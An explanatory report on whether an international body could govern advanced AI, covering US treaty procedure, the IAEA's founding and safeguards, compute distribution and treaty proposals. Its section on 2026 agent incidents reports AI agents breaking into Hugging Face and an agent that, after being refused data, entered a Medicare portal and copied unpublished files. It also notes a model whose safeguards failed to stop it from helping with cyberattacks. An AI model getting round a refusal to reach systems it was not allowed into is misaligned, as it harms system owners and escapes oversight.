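# The prospects for an international body governing advanced AI, and the role of the United States

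## What an international AI body could do and how states are bound by one

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their more capable successors. Many governments, and some of the companies that build these systems, want an international body to oversee them. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States helped to found the IAEA and is home to most of the leading AI companies. Its government now rejects global governance of AI but negotiates with China about AI incidents and military uses of AI. The prospects for an international body therefore depend on what it would do and how much legal obligation the United States would accept for that purpose.

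### Five jobs for an international body

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" tends to combine at least five jobs in one institution: scientific assessment, standard-setting, inspection, joint research and incident warning. Organisations in other fields already do each of these jobs, and they require very different things of their member states.

Scientific assessment would require the least of states. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses independent researchers' findings and publishes a common account, which governments are free to ignore. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a similar "Commission on Frontier AI", in which experts would assess topics such as the possible military or criminal uses of advanced systems and the effect of regulation on innovation. The weak point of such a panel is evidence, because AI developers hold much of the information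 it would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes the appeal of the IPCC's structure, but also the strong commercial and geopolitical incentives that lead developers to understate the risks of their own systems.

A standard-setting body writes rules that its members then put into their own law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does this for money laundering, and its standards are largely why banks around the world must identify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that states could take a similar approach to AI by requiring cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) and harmonising those national rules without a formal treaty.

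Inspection goes further, because outsiders check what a state declares. The IAEA compares a state's declared nuclear material with what its inspectors find on site, and also uses remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It inspects states with their consent and cannot itself punish those that cheat, a limit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects any AI counterpart to share. AI inspection also faces a technical obstacle. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent physical quantity for an AI system's capabilities.

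The standard example of joint research is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. An AI version would probably study safety. It would need money, a great deal of compute and, for much of the interesting work, access to models that private companies own.

Incident warning is the narrowest of the five jobs. The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) legally require states to report outbreaks that could spread across borders, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers these rules as a precedent for AI. Companies may be reluctant to report their own failures to a regulator. American aviation addressed this problem with a reporting system run by NASA, and participants in the risk-modelling workshop cited that system as a model for neutral reporting.

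An international AI body could draw on more than one model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds several proposals that combine functions from different organisations. The choice of functions matters politically, because a government willing to send scientists to a panel may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### How a state takes on a legal duty

A panel of scientists can start work under a political declaration, which is a statement of shared intentions often issued at the end of a summit. Ignoring the declaration can embarrass a government, but the declaration creates no duty under international law, so a later government can legally drop it.

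States need a binding instrument, an agreement that creates legal duties, if they want inspection rights that a state cannot withdraw as soon as they become inconvenient. States usually join one in two steps. A representative first signs the agreed text, which shows that the state intends to join. Under the general law of treaties, the state should then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's main duties do not apply until the state formally accepts them by ratifying the treaty. Many treaties also take effect only once a set number of states have ratified them, so a text may have dozens of signatures without having legal force.

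In the United States, a treaty needs the Senate's consent before the president can ratify it. The Constitution, quoted at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, allows the president to make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". Approval takes 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so 34 opponents can block a treaty, but only 60 votes if 90 are present. Opponents can also try to change the treaty before the final vote. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that senators may first amend the text, and then vote on a "resolution of ratification" that empowers the president to go ahead, rather than on the treaty itself. The president then ratifies the treaty, and can also decline to send it to the Senate at all.

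Neither party will have close to the 67 Senate seats needed to approve a treaty on its own. According to the National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026), Democrats and the independents who sit with them will hold at least 54 seats in the Senate that convenes in January 2027. The races in Alaska and Mississippi were still undecided when the guide appeared. If all of them backed an AI treaty, it would still need 11 to 13 Republican votes, depending on those two races. The change of majority therefore does little to help a treaty that the president and his party oppose.

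Presidents can avoid this by making an executive agreement, a deal with another government that is "not submitted to the Senate" for consent, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. It can still bind the United States internationally. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, others on an earlier treaty or an act of Congress. An act of Congress needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, although a filibuster can raise the Senate's requirement to 60 votes. The president's own authority may well be enough to set up a line on which two governments warn each other of AI accidents. Opening private laboratories to international inspectors would probably require legislation, because the companies would otherwise have good grounds to refuse.

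Negotiating states must first adopt a treaty text, and the voting rule affects whether they can and how strong the text is. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision by objecting, so in a forum of all 193 United Nations members, one state can stop what the other 192 want. Under simple majority voting, 97 votes are enough if every state votes. Consensus tends to produce weak texts or none, but any text it does produce has passed without open objection from powerful states. A majority can adopt a text over those states' objections, but it generally cannot bind a state that voted against the treaty and then declines to ratify it. Majority voting can therefore produce a treaty that the United States could not block but whose duties do not apply to American companies.

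### Why American participation matters

How much that would cost depends on where the industry is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop most of the leading models, are American companies, as is Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch expects the chips that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, makes in 2026 to provide under 4% as much compute as Nvidia's, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

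Ownership of AI compute is even more lopsided than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The difference between location and ownership may explain why published ratios of American to Chinese compute disagree so widely. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, which is about what Epoch's location figures imply. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure of 16 times, which is closer to the ratio by ownership.

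An inspection body without the United States would therefore have access to a minority of the world's AI compute and to few of its most capable models. The United States also controls who may buy the chips, a power no international organisation has. Under a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that rents Chinese companies more compute than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute comes from such rentals, and doubts whether the department will enforce the rule. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If its export controls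 work, the United States has less need of a treaty to restrain its rivals.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of compute would suggest. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Wang estimates the general gap at six to nine months, and 80,000 Hours estimates it at six and a half months.

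Most of the evidence fits an American lead over China of somewhere between six and nine months. Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated this result by treating the race as level. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together on offensive cyber tasks, it fell well short of the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. However, the cyber score came from only one benchmark of 41 tasks.

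The same test showed that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Moonshot had planned from the start to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a copy. An international body that monitored only American data centres would miss such a model, and a visit to Moonshot's own data centre would not recover the copies once the weights were published.

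Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If she is right that American anxiety about the lead is partly psychological, measuring it better will not by itself make Washington more willing to accept common limits. An agreement that visibly bound China as well would address the anxiety more directly, so Beijing's participation is almost as important as Washington's.

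### The agent incidents of 2026

Several times during 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, went beyond a test or training exercise and reached real computer systems. In July, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In mid-June, in a case that came to light later, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused certain data and then got into an old statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae reports that it copied unpublished statistics and internal files, though apparently no personal data. By September, at least four cases of access to Australian government sites were known. Whether the Medicare case was a hack remains in dispute. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts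 grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's own code pointed visitors to an address that required no login, and that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

Even on the milder reading, the events exposed a gap between countries. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on 11 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a general address for reports of security flaws. The Australian government has since responded with national measures. It accepted the recommendations of an urgent review (18 of them, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*), which include compulsory incident reports within fixed deadlines. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory disclosure. A country with a smaller market may find it harder to influence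 a foreign developer, and an international duty to warn would help it most.

Such a duty would have had only a modest effect in the Medicare case, however. It could have removed most of the 30 days between discovery and the email, but it could not have shortened the roughly eight weeks before discovery, when OpenAI itself did not know what its agent had done. Shortening that period requires monitoring models during training, which OpenAI says it now does in real time. A government that does not trust the company's word would want an outsider to check. The incidents thus make a strong case for incident warning and a more contestable one for inspection, which would also require the most of Washington.

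The United States has faced comparable choices since the first years of the nuclear age, so its record partly shows how it might respond. Three questions apply to every case, from the founding of the IAEA to the current talks with Beijing: what did Washington want, what did the agreement become, and what does that show?

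## How the United States came to found the International Atomic Energy Agency

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of the technology everywhere, but the offer failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States helped found in 1957, had a much smaller role and did not control American weapons. The change from the first plan to the second is probably the closest precedent for what the United States might accept from an international AI body while its own companies lead the field.

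### The Baruch Plan

Proposals for international control of atomic weapons predate the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace these proposals from 1944 to 1951 with AI in mind. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the basic science and having an international organisation carry out inspections. A year later Stimson urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly, because negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, records that Truman did not take the advice, though Fischer doubts that Stalin would have responded.

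In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The United States and Britain accepted this condition.

The State Department then set up a committee to develop a proposal, under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work. Their report of March 1946 started from the view that inspection alone would fail. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose in a legal factory.

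The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Governments could keep the safer work, such as power stations that ran on fuel the authority had "denatured", or made unfit for weapons. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The scheme's weak point was that denaturing does not work reliably, as other scientists pointed out soon after the report became public.

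Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan, and Baruch rewrote it. He introduced his version on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). It left mining and refining to private industry and would have let no country veto the punishment of a violator. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, whereas Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack.

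Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a plan with the steps in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time, and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own law.

Each side's plan required the other to go first. Under Baruch's version, outsiders would have surveyed Soviet resources while the United States went on making bombs, and Washington could then have withdrawn, keeping what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had two secrets to bargain with, how far its research had got and how much uranium and thorium it had, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the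 United States decided whether to continue.

Most of the public argument concerned the Security Council veto, which mattered much less. If a major power broke the treaty, the others could respond, and even go to war, whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had campaigned so hard at home to abolish the veto that he could not easily drop the demand. In December 1946, ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan could not work without Soviet consent, the abstentions amounted to a rejection.

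The sincerity of the American offer is still disputed. *The Baruch Plan*, a study the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in the 1970s, treats the offer as a serious attempt. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal, but that Baruch and his team were content to see the talks fail, because failure would leave the United States dominant for decades. They also think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

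Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where Soviet plants were, and so where to bomb. Stalin also seems to have been determined to build his own weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. Some of it is also hindsight, such as Gromyko's statement forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

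American officials also thought they could do without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that this effort controlled 97% of global output. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years later. The United States now hopes to preserve its AI lead partly by controlling exports of chips. The comparison is loose, because advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, but Groves's error is a warning against treating control of a key input as a substitute for an agreement.

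### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

While the talks continued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act gave a civilian commission control of the American programme and tightly restricted what the United States could share with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

The policy slowed the spread of the technology without stopping it, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Secrecy also made bad forecasts harder to challenge, because Groves could dismiss critics of his twenty-year estimate by pointing out that they had not seen his information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that Zaidi and Dafoe apply this lesson to AI, arguing that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations as well as other countries' trust.

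In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower called for an international agency to which the nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The agency would store it safely and distribute it for power, medicine and farming. Eisenhower hoped that these contributions would gradually shrink both superpowers' military stocks until neither could deliver a knock-out blow. He also said that countries could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection. Disagreement over inspection had defeated the Baruch Plan.

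Eisenhower's fuel bank never did what he intended. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactors and bombs, and promised to match other states' contributions. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet one from about 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the fuel bank a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to disarm. The same could be said of denaturing in 1946, which was also supposed to make a political agreement easier but could not replace one.

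The more lasting part of the idea was a bargain with other countries. If nuclear technology was going to spread anyway, the United States could supply it to countries that agreed to use it peacefully and accept inspections. Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954 so that the government could share civilian technology on these terms. Many people thought this reckless. Fischer quotes a British critic who wrote in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the owners of nuclear weapons had tried to spread the industry that makes them. The critics had a point, because India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. In 1978 Congress tightened the conditions on nuclear exports, which Fischer treats as the end of Atoms for Peace.

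### The Statute and the Senate

The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* divides the diplomacy into talks with the Soviet Union and wider talks on a draft statute, the agency's founding treaty. Moscow at first wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons before any agency was created. The United States went ahead with a group of eight countries that did not include the Soviet Union. According to James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, the Soviet attitude changed during 1955, after the group had produced its own draft. The American willingness to start without Moscow may have helped persuade it to join, although Soviet leaders were also becoming more conciliatory on other questions by then.

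Twelve countries, now including the Soviet Union, met in Washington in early 1956 and unanimously approved a revised draft on 18 April. The American report on the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, attributes that unanimity to intensive negotiation and compromise. Wadsworth told the State Department that American interests would be safe under the text, although the Soviet, Indian, Czechoslovak and Australian delegations had reservations. India complained that controls would fall on countries that needed help, while the nuclear powers escaped them.

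In the autumn, 82 countries discussed the draft at a conference in New York, and 70 of them signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, thought it remarkable that every participant had supported a text on such a sensitive subject. Two years later, Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, judged that the most significant thing about the negotiations was that they had succeeded.

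The effort succeeded partly because the Statute required little of states that merely joined. Article XII gave inspectors strong powers, including access at all times to relevant places, people and records, but these applied only to projects that the agency assisted or where governments asked it to apply safeguards. The Statute also required the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute's other terms and any agreements with the state concerned (FCDO, 1958). The United States could therefore help to run the agency without opening any of its own plants to inspection.

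Senators still had doubts. Eisenhower sent them the Statute on 22 March 1957 with his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*, and by early May he was worried enough to discuss their resistance with his advisers. Goodpaster (1957), in *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, lists the objections and the answers that the White House prepared:

| Objection | The administration's answer |
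|---|---|
| The treaty gives away American assets. | It does not. |
| Other countries will learn to make bombs. | They will learn anyway, and the treaty provides a way to start inspecting them. |
| Communist China could join. | China would have to accept inspection, and the United States could leave. |
| The United States already has agreements with individual countries. | Those agreements cover only some friendly countries, and many others face no inspection. |
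| Soviet satellites could obtain American nuclear material. | The United States can direct its contributions to countries with which it has its own treaties. |
| Members could later amend the treaty against American interests. | An amendment needs a two-thirds majority and would bind the United States only if it ratified the change. It could also leave. |

Several of these answers depend on the United States being free to leave the agency or to decide who receives American material. The main positive argument was that other countries would be open to inspection. None of the answers describes inspectors coming to the United States, because the Statute did not require it.

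The White House overstated the protection against amendments. Under Article XVIII of the Statute, as published by the IAEA, an amendment takes effect for every member once two thirds of them have accepted it. A member that objects can leave, but it cannot stay under the old terms. To address this, the Senate attached a condition when it gave its consent on 18 June 1957, after four days of hearings in May. The United States would leave the agency if an amendment took effect after the Senate had formally refused to approve it. The law on American participation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has a matching rule that ends the authority to take part if the Senate votes an amendment down. The same law requires American representatives at the agency to vote as the president instructs, as Justia's *Actions and votes of representatives* (2007) shows.

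Eisenhower ratified the Statute on 29 July 1957. According to the United Nations treaty record, Britain, France and Canada ratified it on the same day, and Romania and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, had already done so.

In principle, the two-thirds Senate majority needed for the treaty had been hard to secure. ProQuest's *Eighty-Fifth Congress* lists Republicans as holding 47 of the 96 seats, so with every senator present Eisenhower would have needed at least 17 Democrats even if his own party had been united, which it was not. The two senators he arranged to see after the May meeting, William Knowland and Bourke Hickenlooper, were both Republicans, and Knowland led the party in the Senate. Eisenhower could address doubts within his own party while relying on Democratic votes.

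Membership soon became routine. In 1962 the Senate voted 80–0 for a package that included enlarging the agency's governing board (Voteview, 1962).

### How safeguards work

Under IAEA safeguards, operators record all the nuclear material that enters or leaves a site, and the state reports the totals to the agency. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material to check the records. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved it.

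Inspectors cannot trace every missing gram, so the agency works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the higher figure allows for losses during manufacture.

Suppose that a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find only 117 kg, the shortfall is:

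100 + 200 − 180 − 117 = 3 kg

Those 3 kg may be in a hidden weapons workshop or stuck in the pipes, or they may never have existed, because every measurement is slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore compare the shortfall with the normal measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they should investigate any shortfall above about 3.3 kg (1.645 × 2), so they would not investigate one of 3 kg. If someone took a full significant quantity of 8 kg, however, the measured shortfall would exceed 3.3 kg about 99% of the time.

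The same method works much less well in a large plant. If 1,000 kg of plutonium passes through between stocktakes and the measurements have an error of 1%, the standard deviation is 10 kg. The alarm threshold rises to about 16.4 kg, and a theft of 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about one time in five. The biggest plants handle several thousand kilograms a year. The IAEA compensates by taking stock more often, measuring material as it moves through the plant and relying more on cameras and seals.

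The agency also has to work quickly, because a state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks. It aims to detect a diversion of that material within about a month. If its board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The dispute over the veto, which took up much of Baruch's time, has thus survived in the system that replaced his plan.

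### How the agency's powers grew

In 1957 most countries had no duty to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The treaty exempts the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, including the United States.

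Although the superpowers could not limit their own arsenals, they could agree on this because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Fischer dates their cooperation inside the IAEA from 1963 and argues that it kept most Cold War disputes out of the agency's meetings.

Other industrial countries objected to the imbalance. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies, and perhaps expose trade secrets, while American competitors operated freely. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to accept IAEA safeguards on American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible civilian sites, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. It has generally chosen only a few, since a state that already has thousands of nuclear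 weapons has little reason to divert fuel from a power station.

The system's largest failure was in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had been visiting. They had verified the declared material correctly, but in practice the agency had not looked for undeclared work.

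The agency's better methods exposed a false declaration by North Korea, but the agency had no means of forcing the country to comply. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspicious sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision after talks with Washington, but it expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and declared its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, more than a decade after the agency had detected the false declaration.

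These cases led to the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it. The United States brought its own version into force in 2009, again excluding activities with direct national security significance.

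The agency took four decades to move from checking individual projects to looking for hidden programmes. The first expansion needed a new treaty, and the Additional Protocol followed a discovery that inspectors made only because Iraq had lost a war. Supporters of a modest AI body often hope that it will grow stronger over time. The IAEA's history suggests that it might, but that it could do so too late if the technology changes in months.

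### What leadership cost the United States

A sceptic could argue that the United States led because it had to give up little to do so. The administration's arguments to the Senate support this reading. The United States kept its weapons, decided where much of its material went and accepted no inspection at home, while other countries opened their plants to inspectors. It gained information about foreign nuclear programmes and a way to share the work of monitoring them. It could also present itself as the country turning nuclear technology to peaceful use.

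The alternative reading is that Washington accepted real limits because it thought they would make the country safer. It gave the Soviet Union a seat on the agency's board, though it could have tried to run the agency with its allies, and it later let the agency take over checking many American nuclear exports. It also promised the agency a large quantity of valuable material, a hundred times what the Soviet Union offered. Fischer adds that, in the agency's early years, no other country showed interest in leading, and many in Europe and elsewhere resisted international controls. A purely cynical government might have preferred to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

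The sceptical reading fits 1957 better. The United States agreed then mostly to share fuel, knowledge and some influence, and it kept its freedom of action in military matters. It accepted limits on its own conduct later, in the inspection agreement of 1980 and the protocol of 2009, and both exempted national security work. American support was valuable even if self-interested, since without it there would probably have been no agency for the NPT to use. But Washington's acceptance of the IAEA gives little reason to expect it to accept inspection of its most sensitive AI work.

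The Baruch Plan is the apparent exception, since it would eventually have required the United States to give up its bombs. But Washington wanted a process it could stop while it was still ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress how unusual the moment was. A world war had just ended, people had seen two cities destroyed, and scientists had great public prestige. Nothing an AI system has done has had a comparable effect on public opinion.

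### The politics of 1957 and today

Eisenhower could promise 5,000 kg of uranium-235 because the American government owned it. Until 1964, federal law did not allow private companies to own such material, although they could use it under licence. He still needed permission from Congress to transfer the uranium, and he told the conference on the Statute that he would seek it, but he did not have to persuade a company to give up its property. An inspection system for AI would need the cooperation of the companies that own today's models and chips, and these companies have investors, trade secrets and customers abroad. Private ownership could also help, since companies that want predictable rules could lobby for a treaty. The nuclear industry of 1957 had hardly any such companies.

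The American lead was also more secure in 1957. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly by then, but it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, and the Statute did nothing to reduce that advantage. The American lead over China in AI is a matter of months, so an agreement that slowed American companies by a year could erase it.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, less than ten weeks after Eisenhower ratified the Statute in 1957. If the Senate had voted after the launch, senators already worried about giving things away might have been harder to persuade, or they might have been more eager to restrain a stronger rival.

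Zaidi and Dafoe point to a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, additional warheads add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, and it brings much larger economic benefits than nuclear technology did in the 1940s and 1950s. A government may therefore find it harder to decide it has enough AI capability. The current administration's refusal to accept global AI rules has political causes too, but a change of administration would not remove this problem.

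The most encouraging part of the comparison is that Washington has something to trade for inspection. In the 1950s it offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that had few other suppliers. It could now offer advanced chips, cloud computing or access to restricted models to governments that agreed to checks on how they used them. It can already attach conditions through export licences. This could be a good bargain for many countries without a large AI industry.

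The bargain would be weaker for AI in two respects. First, reactors need fresh fuel, so a supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer breaks its promises, but a chip keeps working for years after it is sold. Cloud access and models that run on the supplier's own computers are easier to withdraw, so they are better things to trade. Second, a government that dislikes the American terms can turn to openly published Chinese models, at least for the software.

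Atoms for Peace also shows the danger of offering countries a technology in exchange for inspections. For its 1974 nuclear test, India relied on equipment that its suppliers had meant for peaceful use, and AI chips are even easier to repurpose than reactors. If Washington offered chips on the same terms, it would need reasonable confidence that inspectors could detect misuse before the recipients gained the advantage the chips could give them.

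## Proposals for an atomic-agency model for AI and what inspectors could check

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. That many chips are expensive and hard to hide, so an international agency could in principle count them and check what they are being used for. Most proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA start from this idea. They differ on whom the agency should inspect and how it should deal with cheats, and most of them depend on inspection methods that engineers have only begun to test.

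### The main designs

Three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made an early call for such an agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that AI far beyond human ability would probably need "something like an IAEA". Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* described a possible "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set standards and might also monitor compliance. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would certify countries rather than companies. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapted Eisenhower's bargain, so that countries would share in the benefits of AI if they accepted safety rules. The strictest design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and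 colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction.

| Design | Whom the agency would inspect | What triggers inspection | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Companies and other developers | A project passes a set level of capability or compute | The agency could restrict deployment; the proposal names no penalty for states |
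| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | National regulators, or large data centres in the most intrusive version | Membership | Possible loss of AI technology, compute or export markets |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators; companies only where a state asks for this | A state seeks or holds certification | Import bans on goods that rely on the state's AI, and possibly a ban on selling it chips |
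| O'Keefe | Member states | Membership, with reviews by agency staff and by other members | Expulsion, and with it the loss of advanced chips and models |
| Scher and colleagues | Any site with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, and AI researchers | The number of chips, or a training run above 10²² operations | Sanctions first, then action to disrupt the project |

The OpenAI proposal would let inspectors examine developers' systems, demand audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Smaller projects would not need licences or audits. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and countries could then put them into law. The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and does not explain why a government would let foreign inspectors into its leading companies.

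Trager and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving each government to regulate its own companies. The international body would check whether each country's regulator applied the agreed standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. If a country had to ban such imports by law to keep its own certificate, penalties would follow almost automatically, and governments would have to act together to prevent them rather than to impose them. The threat would work better against a small exporter than against the United States, because so much of the world's software uses American AI that a ban would probably hurt the countries imposing it.

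O'Keefe's design suits Washington better because it relies on the power the United States already has over the chip supply chain. By O'Keefe's count, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the chain's value, so together they could cut off a country that broke the rules. Members would also share the benefits of AI, for example through cash or subsidised access to models or computing capacity. A country could, however, take the shared chips or models and then leave. The threat of exclusion will also weaken if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

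MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations worldwide, possibly for decades. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that both countries are essential because an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models.

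The draft leaves existing chips in place to preserve their safe uses, so a country could abandon the treaty and resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the industry that makes them might delay a restart by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for such a treaty and that the United States would give up its lead. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

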